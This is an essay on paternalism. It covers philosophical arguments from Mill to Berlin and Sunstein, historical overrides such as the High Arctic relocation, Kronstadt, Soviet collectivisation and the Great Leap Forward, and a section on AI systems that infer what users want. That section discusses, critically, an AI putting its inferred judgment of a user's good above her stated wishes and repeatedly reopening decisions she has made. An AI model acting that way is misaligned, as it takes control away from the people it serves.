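# Overriding people for their own good: the historical record and what it implies for AI systems

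## What it means to override people for their own good

Overriding people for their own good means acting on them, or deciding for them, against what they say they want, on the grounds that they will be better off. Philosophers call this paternalism. Many states practice it in mild forms, such as requiring motorcyclists to wear helmets and workers to pay into a pension. Governments, churches, ruling parties and doctors have used the same reasoning to justify far more drastic acts, such as resettling communities and treating patients who refused.

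The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the classic objection in *On Liberty* (1859), that a person's own good is never a sufficient reason to compel him. Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1971), found two arguments in Mill. The first is that choosing for oneself has value, however badly one chooses. The second is a prediction that when the public interferes with purely personal conduct, "the odds are that it interferes wrongly and in the wrong place". Dworkin thought this prediction could support only a presumption against interfering, not an absolute ban. Mill's critic James Fitzjames Stephen had complained long before that nobody had proved adults know their own interests so well that compulsion could never help them. How often such interference goes wrong is a historical question, and it now has practical importance for designers of AI systems that infer what people need.

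### The High Arctic relocation

In 1953 Canadian officials began recruiting Inuit families from Inukjuak, in northern Quebec, to resettle in the High Arctic about 2,000 kilometres away. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia, Inukjuak then had around 500 people, a school, a nursing station and a trading store, and the land around it was rich in wildlife. *The High Arctic Relocation* (1994), the report of a public inquiry by the Royal Commission on Aboriginal Peoples, reconstructed what the officials had intended and what followed. Its findings show the five parts of this kind of override.

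Officials thought they knew better than the Inuit what was good for them. They believed that the Inuit were becoming dependent on "handouts", a word that covered family allowances and old-age pensions as well as relief, and that more hunting would restore their self-reliance. They thought of the move as rehabilitation. Government departments, the police, the Anglican and Catholic churches and the Hudson's Bay Company all agreed that relocation would help. The evidence of dependence was poor. In 1953 hunting at Inukjuak was good, fur trapping was near the peak of its cycle, and no able-bodied Inuit there was on relief.

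Officials then discounted objections. They knew how attached the Inuit were to their homeland and kin, but Arctic administrators at the time did not usually take Inuit wishes into account. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police did the recruiting, and the officer at Inukjuak saw his job as persuading people to join a project that would benefit them. Nobody told the families that the government thought they needed rehabilitating, or that it would split them between separate settlements. Inuit in that period could take even a well-meant wish from a policeman as an order. Officials had few objections to dismiss because they had set up the recruitment in a way that made objecting unlikely.

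Enforcement involved no overt force. The plan moved people who were used to earning money and buying goods to a place where they had to hunt to survive. The police ran a thinly stocked store, had orders to give trappers no credit, and often recorded pensions and family allowances in a ledger when the store had no goods to provide.

Officials took hunting as a sign of self-reliance, but people in the High Arctic would hunt whether they were content or desperate to go home. Officials therefore reported again and again that the families were doing well, and this feedback failed to show that anything might be wrong.

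The police and the responsible department had promised the families that they could end the arrangement by returning, and recorded the promise in memoranda that still exist. The department made no plan to honour it and gave the families no way to travel back. For years the government denied knowing of any such promise.

The families arrived with 60 caribou skins for clothing and bedding but needed 600. The commission judged the plan itself unsound as well as badly carried out. It recorded an exception for some Inuit from Pond Inlet who had moved to Resolute Bay and found the arrangement satisfactory. They had relied less on trade to begin with. It is useful to keep the five parts separate because each can fail without the others. A mistaken claim to know better does limited damage when people can leave and their complaints reach someone who can act on them, but neither was true at Grise Fiord.

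### Paternalism, soft and hard

Dworkin later set out three conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. A person X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing (or omitting) Z when:

1. Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
2. X does this without Y's consent;
3. X does it only because X believes that Z will improve Y's welfare, or in some way promote Y's interests, values or good.

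Overriding someone does not require force, since lying and withholding information can also count as interference. Consent can be missing even when nobody has objected, because a person may not know what others are doing to him. Both points matter for the Inukjuak families, who were officially volunteers. They agreed to a better life among plentiful game but did not get it, and nobody took them home when they said they wanted to go back.

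Some compulsion falls outside the definition. When Odysseus's crew tied him to the mast and ignored his pleas, they were following his earlier orders. Workers who all want a forty-hour week may need a law to stop them from undercutting one another, and Dworkin regards such a law as giving effect to their judgment. Nudges, such as enrolling employees in a pension they can easily leave, remove no option and aim at goals the person already holds. A nudge becomes an override once it works against what the person has asked for.

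The most important division is between soft and hard paternalism, and it goes back to an example of Mill's. A man sets out across a bridge that an officer knows is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill says the officer may seize him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the man hears the warning and still wants to cross, the choice is his. Joel Feinberg, in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, turned this into the rule that the state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or when it must step in briefly to find out whether it is. Soft paternalism allows no more than this. Hard paternalism also protects competent adults from "the harmful consequences even of their fully voluntary choices", a phrase of Feinberg's quoted in Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*.

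Feinberg tried the rule on a patient who asks for a harmful drug. If the patient wrongly believes that the drug is harmless, refusing him protects him from his own ignorance. If he says he wants the harm, the request is odd enough to presume that he is not himself, though he may try to prove otherwise before a tribunal. The tribunal decides only whether the choice is really his, not whether it is wise. The hard case is the patient who knows the risk and thinks the pleasure is worth it. Feinberg argued that if the state forbids him the drug outright, it tells him that his informed judgment of what is worthwhile counts for less than its own.

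Voluntariness comes in degrees, though, and Feinberg required more of it as the harm grew graver and harder to reverse. That gives anyone who wants to override a choice a reason to call it uninformed or confused. A propane explosion in 1973 left Dax Cowart, a young Texan, with burns over two-thirds of his body, and for more than a year he demanded that his doctors stop treating him. According to Winslade's *A Tribute for Dax Cowart (1947-2019)*, they disregarded him on the ground that he was incompetent, even though his psychiatrist repeatedly declared him competent. The doctors gave a justification for soft paternalism, but what they did was hard paternalism. Historical cases should be examined the same way, by comparing what the overriders claimed about people's capacity to choose with what the evidence showed.

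None of this proves that hard paternalism is always wrong. Arneson thinks an absolute ban on it is fanatical, because the good at stake for a person is sometimes enormous and the interference slight. A seat-belt rule and a theocracy that prescribes every choice in life both restrict self-determination, but it would be strange to condemn them equally. This seems right, and it is a reason to look at how particular overrides turned out.

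Two more terms recur in these cases. *Expressed wishes* are what people say, vote for, choose or refuse. *True interests* are what someone else says they want or need beneath those wishes, or in spite of them. Putting true interests ahead of expressed wishes is easiest to justify when people are mistaken about facts. A man who jumps from a window expecting to float has misjudged his means, whereas a man who jumps because he prizes spontaneity has an end that others reject. Claims about true interests tend to move from correcting people's means to correcting their ends, a move the philosopher Isaiah Berlin attacked. The families at Inukjuak hoped for better hunting and government support, but officials claimed it was in their interest to do without the support.

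### Which cases count

A case belongs in the record only if those who overrode people said they were doing it for those people's own good. This excludes conquest for land or revenue. It also excludes sterilisation for the sake of "the race", because the supposed beneficiary is not the person sterilised. If those responsible also claimed to be protecting the person sterilised, the case would be included as a mixed one.

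The "only because" in Dworkin's third condition would be too strict for this purpose. Grill argues in *The Normative Core of Paternalism* that people nearly always have several reasons for what they do, so a "solely" test may leave no paternalistic actions at all. A "mainly" test also fails, because an interference might go ahead chiefly for other reasons and yet never have happened without the appeal to the person's good. Grill instead applies the word "paternalistic" to a particular reason paired with a particular interference. Following this idea, a case is included here if one reason for the interference was the person's own good, and it is labelled "mixed" if there were other reasons too.

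Canada's motives for the High Arctic relocation seem to have been mixed. The government worried at the time that the American presence in the Arctic would weaken its claim to the islands. The commission concluded that sovereignty was a material consideration but that the primary concerns were social and economic. By then the government maintained that sovereignty had played no part, and a report it had commissioned rejected the Inuit claims of mistreatment. The journal article *Out in the cold* disputes that report and cites documents suggesting that one motive was to establish "effective occupation".

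That dispute raises the possibility that the official reason was a pretext. Grill's *Paternalism by and towards Groups* (2018) distinguishes the motives people act on from the reasons they officially cite, "perhaps only rhetorically", and adds that members of a group may each have different ones. Nobody can now know the motives of everyone who approved the relocation, so three working rules help.

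- The justification must date from the override itself. Reasons drift: Dworkin notes that a helmet law may begin as protection for riders, and that Rhode Island's highest court upheld one partly because injured riders might become a charge on the public.
- Conduct counts for more than professions, above all where the stated good and some other aim pull apart. When supplies failed to reach the High Arctic, the commission found, cost outweighed Inuit welfare, and it thought the government would have rushed missing winter clothing to its own staff.
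- A case in which conduct belies the justification stays in the record, marked as a possible pretext.

The last rule may look unfair to people who are truly benevolent. But a benevolent justification has effects whether or not the person giving it believes it. It wins over churches and junior officials, and it makes objectors look ungrateful. Excluding cases where the justification may be insincere would also allow a defender of paternalism to dismiss each failure as insincere and keep the successes. But including them inflates the count of honest misjudgments with pretexts. Any failure rate should therefore be given both with and without the doubtful cases.

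### Three tests of whether an override went wrong

Under **the own-aims test**, an override succeeds if it achieves what the overriders said it would. This is close to a standard definition in the study of public policy. IPAA Queensland's *Success and failure in policy and how to fail forward with flair* (2024), drawing on the political scientist Allan McConnell, counts a policy as a failure if it misses its proponents' goals, or if it meets great opposition or has almost no support. The own-aims test uses only the part about goals. It is the most generous of the tests, because the overriders pick the target. The High Arctic relocation, for example, was succeeding by the outward sign that officials had chosen. An override may also have several aims, and McConnell's *Policy success, policy failure and grey areas in-between* observes that policies often succeed in some respects and not in others.

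Under **the later-endorsement test**, an override is judged by whether the people overridden approved of it afterwards, once they were free to say so. The test comes from Dworkin's account of parents, who restrict a child as "a wager" that the child will one day see the wisdom of it. The freedom to say so matters a great deal when the people asking also control the supplies of the people answering. Approval can also be a product of the override itself, in which case it does not vindicate the override. Even sincere approval does not settle whether the interference was permissible. In Arneson's example, young adults choose to smoke knowing that older smokers tend to regret it. On Feinberg's view, stopping them would still be hard paternalism, because the choice is theirs now.

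**The comparison test** is whether people were better off than they would have been had others followed their expressed wishes. This is the question most people care about and the hardest to answer, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. The answer also depends on what counts as being better off. Health and income can be measured, but if a person's good includes running her own life, every override causes a loss that the measurable gains have to outweigh.

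An invented case shows how the tests can disagree. A pension fund refuses to let Ana, a 55-year-old cook, withdraw her savings to open a restaurant, because it wants her to have an income in old age. At 75 she has that income, so the fund has achieved its aim. But she tells an independent interviewer that the fund had no right to stop her, so the refusal fails the later-endorsement test. Suppose a friend with the same savings opened a similar restaurant on the same street. If the friend prospered, the refusal probably left Ana worse off too. If the friend went bankrupt, the refusal probably left Ana richer, though she may resent it just as much.

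Cowart's life was a real case of this kind. He survived, took a law degree in 1986, and in a public conversation with the law professor Robert Burt (Cowart and Burt, in *Confronting Death*) called himself happier than most people. He admitted that he had been wrong about what his life would be like, but denied that this made the doctors right, and said that in the same circumstances he would again want the freedom to refuse treatment and die. His main reason for refusing had been the pain, which he later learned the hospital could have done much more to control. It took him seven years to find life worthwhile again. The doctors achieved their aim. On the comparison test, he was better off if the later decades outweigh the treatment and those seven years, and he was better placed than anyone to judge that. On the endorsement test, he approved of his life but not of the override. Anyone applying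 that test has to ask people about the decision itself, because asking whether they are glad of how things turned out will make the people who made it look better than they should.

Even a reliable count of failures would not show whether anyone can tell in advance which cases of paternalism will do more good than harm. The Stanford entry notes that this matters even if paternalism usually does more harm than good. A rule might allow the exceptions if people can identify them beforehand. Otherwise, someone who judges rules by their consequences should reject paternalism altogether, including the cases that would have turned out well.

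### Where AI systems face the same choice

Some AI systems now infer what people want from what they do. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) presents one that infers users' motivations from their recorded behaviour and uses those inferences to generate actions. Its designers name paternalism among the risks and add that AI output often has an authoritative tone that hides how much judgment went into it. Such a system has both its own inference about what a person wants and what she says when asked. When the two conflict, it has to act on one of them, and acting on its inference over what she says is an override in the sense used here.

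*Positive Alignment* (2026), which argues for AI that supports human flourishing, asks when a system might resist a user's stated preferences for the sake of her longer-term good. It leaves open both this question and who has the standing to define flourishing. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for well-being, proposes safeguards. Users would choose how much pushback they want, see brief reasons for it that refer to their own stated goals, and be able to override it.

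A doctor can challenge a patient's decision without overriding it. Burt thought a doctor who hears a refusal should ask why and argue, and Cowart agreed that he would himself confront a patient in his old position. They disagreed about how long this may go on before the doctor must accept the patient's answer. Burt wanted time, but Cowart said that in his circumstances the limit was one day. The same problem arises when an AI system keeps returning to a decision its user has already made, and software, unlike a doctor, does not get tired of a conversation. Giving users control over the pushback helps, but defaults, labels and the framing of an interface can still steer people who have opted in. *Position* acknowledges this and recommends auditing those choices too.

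## The argument that people do not know their true interests

The officials who moved the Inukjuak families thought they knew what was good for them. Some rulers and philosophers have gone further and claimed that the people they were forcing already wanted, deep down, the very thing they were resisting. The argument usually runs like this:

1. A person has a real or rational self, distinct from the everyday self with its appetites, fears and habits.
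2. What the real self wants can differ from what the person says she wants.
3. Somebody else can know what the real self wants, sometimes better than she does.
4. Whoever makes her act on those wants is only carrying out her own will, and so is not really coercing her.

The idea of a divided self is familiar from ordinary life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* gives the example of a driver who turns off her route to buy cigarettes, knowing that she will probably miss a train to an appointment she cares about. She wishes she were free of the craving, so it makes sense to say that she really wants to get to the appointment. But the evidence for this is her own testimony, so anyone who uses the idea of a divided self to overrule a person's testimony needs other evidence.

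If the real self exists and somebody else knows what it wants, forcing the driver past the shop might satisfy it. But the conclusion that nobody is coercing her also requires the premise that the self who objects does not count. People who make the argument seldom state this premise openly.

### Rousseau's citizen

The best-known statement of the conclusion is in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *The Social Contract* (1762), which looks for a form of association in which each person joins with all the others yet obeys only himself. Rousseau's solution was the general will, which citizens share as members of the community and which aims at the common interest. Each citizen also has a particular will, which aims at his own advantage and can conflict with the general will. Rousseau wrote that the whole body of citizens will compel anyone who refuses to obey the general will, which means only that he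 will be "forced to be free".

Rousseau also held in *The Social Contract* that the people always wills its own good but often fails to see it, and so needs a lawgiver of extraordinary insight. Individuals who see the good and reject it, he wrote, "must be compelled to bring their wills into conformity with their reason". In the chapter *Voting*, he asked how a man can be free under laws he voted against. He answered that the assembly asks citizens whether a proposal conforms to the general will, not whether they like it. A citizen on the losing side has found out that he was mistaken about the general will, and he would not have been free if his opinion had won.

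Rousseau attached conditions to all this. His lawgiver may only propose laws, which bind no one until the people freely vote for them. The reasoning about the outvoted citizen holds only while the majority still carries the general will. And the man Rousseau wants to force to be free enjoys the rights of a citizen but will not perform the duties. He is more like a tax dodger than a dissident, and compelling him is close to Dworkin's law on the forty-hour week. Brooke (2017), in *Isaiah Berlin and the Origins of the ‘Totalitarian’ Rousseau*, says that Isaiah Berlin's use of the phrase about forcing people to be free has "literally nothing to do with" what Rousseau was arguing. Brooke thinks Berlin took his Rousseau partly from the Russian Marxist Georgi Plekhanov and partly from an English quarrel over nineteenth-century idealist philosophers, who, unlike Rousseau, had theories of "true selves"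 and "real wills".

Brooke seems right about that passage. The chapter on voting is more troubling because its conditions are hard to check. Rousseau took near-unanimity as a sign that the general will prevailed, and long debates and dissension as a sign that private interests did. But he also observed that unanimity returns when citizens have lost their liberty and vote out of fear or flattery. So a lopsided result could mean either that the general will prevails or that citizens are no longer free. A ruler who keeps Rousseau's formula but abolishes the free vote removes the only check Rousseau provided.

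### What Berlin granted and what he rejected

In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin defined negative liberty as the area within which a person can act without interference from others, and positive liberty as being one's own master. He described how positive liberty can turn into a defence of tyranny. Self-mastery suggests that one part of a person rules and another part needs ruling. People identify the ruling part with reason, and then sometimes with something larger than the individual, such as a church, a class or a state. Whoever speaks for the church or the state can then claim to speak for the real self of every member.

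Berlin thought it possible, and at times justifiable, to coerce people for the sake of a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue themselves if they were not "blind or ignorant or corrupt". He even allowed that this might enlarge their liberty. But he rejected the further claim that they have therefore willed it. He called it a "monstrous impersonation" to treat what a man would hypothetically choose if he were wiser as the man's own choice.

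The description of coercion affects how the coercer behaves, even though the man undergoes the same treatment either way. In the lecture, Berlin wrote that he would give up some freedom to relieve misery, but that "a sacrifice is not an increase in what is being sacrificed". An official who admits that she is coercing people has to justify their loss of freedom, so she has a reason to look for milder means and to stop if the benefit fails to appear. An official who believes she is carrying out their real will has no such reasons, and their resistance convinces her that they need her.

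Berlin admitted that people could abuse negative liberty in the same way, by saying that the man whom nobody may obstruct is the "real" man within. His claim that positive liberty lends itself more easily to abuse was about history, and it does not show that everyone who believes in a higher self will become a tyrant. The Victorian philosopher T. H. Green defined true freedom as the power to make the best of oneself. Berlin called Green a genuine liberal but warned that many tyrants could use this definition.

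### How an objection becomes a symptom

Later in the lecture Berlin imagines a legislator who has learnt from Kant that rational people would approve any rational law. The legislator can judge whether his law is rational only by his own reason. He concludes that if you disapprove of it, you must to that extent be irrational, and that if he sends you to prison, that is evidence that you failed to listen to your own reason. Once he has reasoned this way, no objection could show him that the law is bad.

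Four common diagnoses can have the same effect.

| Diagnosis | How it explains an objection | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| False consciousness | Workers oppose the party because the ruling class has shaped their beliefs | Workers who have heard all sides, including the party's, still oppose it |
| Immaturity | The people objecting are not yet able to judge | They pass a test of judgment that both sides accepted beforehand |
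| Lack of insight | The illness prevents the patient from seeing that he is ill | An independent examiner finds no illness, or he stays well without treatment |
| Cognitive bias | She spends now because she gives the present too much weight | She makes the same choice a year in advance, with the figures in front of her |

Lenin and the Hungarian philosopher György Lukács supplied the version of the argument that ruling parties relied on, and Mill himself exempted what he called "backward" societies from his principle of liberty. Such diagnoses can be plausible. Propaganda works, children misjudge risks, some psychotic patients do not know that they are ill, and many people save less than they mean to. The problem arises when the only evidence for the diagnosis is the person's objection, which the diagnosis is then used to dismiss.

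An objection is evidence against an override only if people are more likely to object when the override is bad for them than when it is good for them. If they would object just as often in either case, they would also agree just as often in either case, so their agreement would not be evidence for the override. People who override others seldom accept this, and they discount refusals while publicizing letters of thanks.

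Take an illustrative case. A doctor is 70% sure that a patient is ill, and thinks him equally likely to admit it or deny it. If an admission would raise her confidence to 80%, a denial has to lower it to 60%, because the two outcomes must average out at the 70% she started with:

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 60% = 70%

Suppose a doctor is 70% confident that a patient has a mental illness. If her confidence rises when he admits the illness, and also when he denies it because she takes denial as a lack of insight, she has made a mistake. She knew beforehand that he would say one or the other, so she could have raised her estimate without asking him. She may consistently give his denial very little weight, but only if her 70% rests on something other than his answer, such as his symptoms or history.

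Mill's unsafe bridge is a good example of a diagnosis that can be tested. The officer supposes that the man does not know about the danger, and can check by telling him and seeing whether he still wants to cross. Dax Cowart's doctors also had an independent check, a psychiatrist's examination, but they continued to treat him after it contradicted their diagnosis. A diagnosis of this kind is credible when there is evidence for it besides the disagreement, and when it does not apply to everyone who disagrees. If a party finds false consciousness in all of its opponents and none of its supporters, the term means little more than "opponent".

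According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Christman holds that positive liberty depends on how a person came by her desires, not on what they are. On this view, a Muslim woman who says she accepts her community's fundamentalist doctrines is unfree if indoctrination or deceit produced that wish, but free if she knew of other reasonable options and weighed them. An investigator can look into this without first deciding how she ought to live. Christman also holds that forcing her to live differently could never make her freer, so even a correct finding of indoctrination would support giving her information and real alternatives, but not compelling her.

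Correctly explaining why people object to a policy does not answer their objection. A worker who gets all his opinions from his employer's newspaper may still be right that the party's farm policy will fail.

### Can people be wrong about what they want?

Charles Taylor argued in *What's Wrong with Negative Liberty* (1979) that people can be wrong about their own desires. A man's fear of public speaking may keep him out of the career he wants, or his spite may wreck a relationship he values. These obstacles are internal, and he may not recognise them. Taylor concluded that a person is not the final authority on whether his desires are truly his own, but he denied that any official body could be. People differ in what fulfils them, so no doctrine could tell officials how to put a given person right, though friends who know him well might have good advice. One can therefore accept, as Taylor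 did, that the self is divided and that people misread their own desires, without giving the state authority to override them.

Peter Railton tried to define a person's true interests precisely. In *Facts and Values* (1986), he proposed that a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he considered his actual situation with full and vivid information and no errors of reasoning. *Moral Realism*, from the same year, describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will be hard on his stomach. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton's definition uses "want himself to want" because what the informed person wants for his own use may differ from what would be good for his actual self. For example, a fully informed traveller has no use for a guidebook, but he would want his uninformed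 self to pick one up.

Theories like this have two well-known difficulties. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), argued that no single informed person could compare all the lives open to her from the inside, because living some of them means not knowing about the others. For example, an Amish life feels the way it does to someone who has known nothing else partly because she doesn't know about other lives. Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), asked why I should defer to a fully informed version of myself. Absorbing so much information might change her so much that she no longer shared my concerns, and I might then have no more reason to follow her advice than a stranger's.

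These objections seem to matter little in Lonnie's case, because he lacks only one or two facts that anybody can tell him, but they matter a great deal for judgments about whole ways of life. Proposals that AI systems should follow people's "extrapolated volition", roughly what they would want if they knew more and thought better, face the same problem. Railton's theory also concerns what is good for Lonnie, and it does not give anyone permission to force him to drink water.

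Sarah Conly thinks the state should sometimes use force. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), she argues from the psychology of bias that people predictably choose bad means to their own ends, and that letting them fail shows them little respect. She would ban cigarettes, for example. She limits such laws to cases where the conduct defeats people's own long-term aims, the law would work and do more good than harm, and no more efficient measure would do as well. She openly defends coercion, as her subtitle, *Justifying Coercive Paternalism*, makes clear, so Berlin's objection to calling coercion freedom does not apply to her.

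I think the weak point is the phrase "people's own long-term aims".

A smoker may want both to live long and to smoke, and someone has to decide how much each aim matters. Conly cannot infer their relative importance from the smoker's behaviour, because she regards that behaviour as the product of bias. She cannot rely much on his defence of smoking either, since bias may explain that too. A ban also applies to smokers who understand the risks and still prefer to smoke. For them it is hard paternalism in Feinberg's sense, whether or not it is for other smokers.

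### "As judged by themselves"

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed steering people, without forcing them, towards choices that make them better off "as judged by themselves". This standard is meant to keep the planner's own values out. They described mistakes as choices that people would have made differently with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. "As judged by themselves" therefore sometimes refers to the actual person's judgement and sometimes to that of an idealised version of the person, and the two can disagree.

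Behavioural economists have found that people's choices vary with context in ways inconsistent with standard theory. A common response is to call the variation a mistake and reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on had they reasoned correctly. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object that this assumes "an inner rational agent" trapped inside "an outer psychological shell", a picture they find psychologically and philosophically problematic.

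Thaler and Sunstein's own cafeteria example shows why a planner may be unable to identify a person's true preference. Suppose a customer takes cake when it is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is there. A planner who wants to respect her true preference has to decide which of the two she really prefers. Correcting her reasoning may not help, since she may have made no error. She knows how cake tastes and how it affects her weight, and she wants it more when she sees it first. She may have no fixed ranking of cake and fruit for the planner to find.

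The number of economists this criticism applies to is disputed. In *'On the Econ within'*, a reply to the philosopher Daniel Hausman, Infante and colleagues acknowledged that he did not fully endorse the approach they were criticising. *Permissible preference purification* (2023) identifies the contested assumption as the claim that true preferences do not depend on context. Rejecting that assumption does not imply that people never make mistakes about what they want. Lonnie's craving for milk still counts as a mistake, because he would drop it if he learned one fact.

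Berlin's objection to appeals to a "real self" seems to apply to the economists' inner agent too. Spisiak (2023), in *Isaiah Berlin's Liberal Humanism*, reads him as objecting to paternalists who divide a person into parts and claim to act for the "true" one, because this puts a hypothetical self ahead of the actual self. A planner who acts on reconstructed preferences does the same. But arranging a cafeteria to favor fruit is less coercive than imprisonment, because customers can still choose other food.

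Sunstein later gave some ground in *"Better off, as judged by themselves"* (2018), which distinguishes nudges that help people get what they already wanted, as a satellite navigation system does, from nudges that shape what people come to want. He accepted that people nudged in the second way may be content with whichever outcome the nudge produces, in which case their own judgement does not pick out one answer. If a planner moves the fruit forward and her customers approve, she has learnt less than she may think, because they might have approved of the cake just as readily.

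## Rule by a party that claims to know the workers' interests

Marxist parties claimed to know the hidden interests of an entire class, whereas a cafeteria planner guesses at the hidden preferences of her customers. In Russia and China, these parties used state power to act on that claim. Their supporters called such a party the vanguard of the working class.

### From a pamphlet to one-party rule

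In his 1902 pamphlet *What is to be Done*, the revolutionary Lenin wrote that strikers in Russia in the 1890s knew they were in conflict with their employers, but could not know that their interests were irreconcilable with the whole political and social system. He argued that workers everywhere had learnt by their own efforts only to form unions, fight employers and press for labour laws, and that socialist consciousness "would have to be brought to them from without".

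Lenin's admirers dispute how much contempt for workers these passages show. O'Toole, a socialist writer, called them a godsend to people who want to paint Lenin as an elitist. "From without" meant from outside the quarrel between workers and employers, so a politically active worker could bring the message too. Lenin also had no means of compelling anyone in 1902. He argued in the pamphlet that workers misjudge their interests and that others can see those interests better, but someone can believe both and still rely on persuasion.

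György Lukács gave the idea a philosophical form in *Class Consciousness* (1920). The essay begins with Marx's remark that what matters is what the working class is and what its nature will force it to do, not what goal some workers, or even all of them, currently have in view. Lukács defined class consciousness as the thoughts people would have if they fully grasped their economic position and the interests that arise from it. He called this "imputed" consciousness, and it is neither the sum nor the average of what workers actually think.

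Imputed class consciousness resembles the view of Railton's fully informed self, but it can't be tested in the same way. Somebody can tell Lonnie that he is dehydrated and see whether he still wants milk, but nobody can consult a class that has fully understood its place in history. The wishes imputed to the class therefore depend on the theory of whoever imputes them. For Lukács the party was the organised form of class consciousness, which left the party to vouch for its own insight. Decades later he conceded that on his account it would be "a miracle" if imputed consciousness ever turned into revolutionary practice.

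Lenin's Bolshevik party seized power in late 1917 and let a planned election for a Constituent Assembly go ahead. It won about a quarter of the votes, far fewer than the Socialist Revolutionaries, whom most peasants supported. Lenin argued that the Socialist Revolutionaries had split after the candidate lists were drawn up, that public opinion had since changed, and that the interests of the revolution stood above the assembly's formal rights. The Bolsheviks closed the assembly after one sitting. Rosa Luxemburg, a Marxist who sympathised with the revolution, replied that if the assembly was out of date, the Bolsheviks should have held a new election. That would have tested Lenin's claim about public opinion, but he did not hold one, and by the early 1920s his party had suppressed all other parties.

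### Kronstadt

Kronstadt was the island naval base guarding Petrograd, and its sailors had been among the Bolsheviks' fiercest supporters in 1917. At the end of February 1921, after a wave of strikes in the city, the crews of two battleships passed a fifteen-point resolution. They wanted new elections by secret ballot to the soviets, the workers' councils in whose name the party ruled, saying the existing soviets no longer expressed the will of workers and peasants. They also wanted free speech for workers, peasants and left-wing parties, equal rations, and freedom for peasants to work their land as they liked, provided they hired nobody.

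The government blamed the revolt on a former tsarist general. Lenin told a party congress that March that it showed the influence of small property owners, and that this influence was more dangerous than the armies the party had beaten in the civil war. Bolsheviks also said that the class-conscious sailors of 1917 had left and raw peasant recruits had replaced them. The historian Israel Getzler, in *Kronstadt 1917–1921* (1983), checked this claim against the service records of the two battleships. Among about 2,000 men whose enlistment dates are known, more than nine in ten had joined by the end of 1917.

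Troops crossed the ice on the night of 16 March and had taken the fortress by the 18th. Just before the assault, on the last day of the congress, delegates had resolved that only the Communist Party could withstand the "petty-bourgeois vacillations" of the working masses. Under this doctrine, workers showed class consciousness by agreeing with the party, and the party could attribute any disagreement to the influence of small proprietors, so no strike or vote could count as evidence against it.

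Yet the congress also replaced the seizure of peasants' grain with a tax, as peasants had been demanding for years. The leaders had evidently learnt something from the unrest. But the congress banned organised factions inside the party, which made it harder for anyone to warn the leaders of later problems.

### Soviet collectivisation

At the end of the 1920s, Joseph Stalin's government forced peasants into collective farms. The party said that large farms would lift peasants out of poverty and free them from their richer neighbours, the "kulaks". It also wanted cheap grain for the cities and for export, so this is a mixed case. By March 1930 officials had enrolled more than half of all peasant households. Stalin then published an article accusing local officials of excessive zeal and insisting that membership was voluntary. Within a few months the share enrolled had fallen below a quarter.

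Few overrides have shown people's wishes so clearly. The party resumed the pressure that autumn anyway, and Stalin treated shortfalls in grain deliveries as sabotage. The historians R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft estimate that up to 6.5 million people died in the famine that followed.

### The Great Leap Forward

In 1957 Mao Zedong warned Chinese party members not to repeat "Stalin's mistake" of taking too much grain, which he believed had turned Soviet peasants against their government. A year later he launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China and multiply its harvests within a few years. The party promised peasants abundance, but it also wanted steel and national power. Much of what follows comes from *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015).

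By the late 1950s the state had collectivised the land, banned private trade in food and private stores of grain, and stopped peasants from moving away. Peasants ate in communal kitchens, which at first served large meals. If a harvest failed, only the state could make up the loss.

At the start of each year, the central government set a grain quota for every province. Provinces divided their quotas among prefectures, which divided theirs among counties. The government aimed to take all the grain that peasants didn't need for food and seed.

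**Inflated reports.** In 1957 a purge of supposed "rightists" sent many capable officials, including statisticians, to re-education. Those who remained had good reason to show enthusiasm, and many claimed greatly exaggerated yields. The government first announced a 1958 grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, but the official figure published after Mao's death was about 200 million. Local leaders had also long under-reported harvests to keep grain for their villages, so Beijing could blame any low figure on hidden grain, and the party ran campaigns against hiding it. Officials could not tell from a report alone whether a village had no grain or had hidden it well.

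In July 1959 the party's leaders met at Lushan. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, was the only high-level leader known to have voiced concern about a possible famine, and he put his criticisms in a letter to Mao. Mao circulated the letter, denounced Peng and removed him from his post. Other leaders doubted that output had fallen, and argued that if it had, the cause was weak enforcement of collective farming. Schoenhals (2008), in *Yang Xianzhen's Critique of the Great Leap Forward*, reports that Mao's ally Kang Sheng later described Peng and Yang, a party philosopher, as two critics in close harmony, "One soldier" and "One civilian".

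Peng had spoken months before the state's autumn grain procurement, so there was still time to reduce it. Grain output per head fell by about 15% in 1959, but the state increased the share of the harvest it took by more than a quarter over the previous year.

The communal kitchens ran out of food early in 1960, during the famine. Peasants illegally ate unripe crops from the fields. Deaths peaked that spring, and the old and the very young died at the highest rates.

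The government began to respond systematically only in the summer of 1960, after a large proportion of the deaths had occurred. It sent workers back from the cities, let households cook for themselves again and often ignored black-market trade in food. In 1961 it shipped grain into the countryside, using up 30 million tonnes of reserves that planners had stored in case of natural disaster, and the famine ended.

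The Leap failed the own-aims test completely, since the party had promised abundance and the result was famine. The later-endorsement test is of little use here because the government restricted news of the famine and used propaganda to blame it on the weather and corrupt local officials. It also tried to remake people's beliefs more broadly through "thought reform", as Soviet leaders had with their "New Soviet Man". Any gratitude survivors later expressed towards the party may therefore be induced endorsement, meaning approval that the override itself produced.

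### How many people died

Estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond what would have occurred in ordinary years, range from 16.5 million (the demographer Ansley Coale, 1981) through 30 million (Judith Banister, 1987) to 45 million (the historian Frank Dikötter, 2010). Nobody recorded excess deaths directly.

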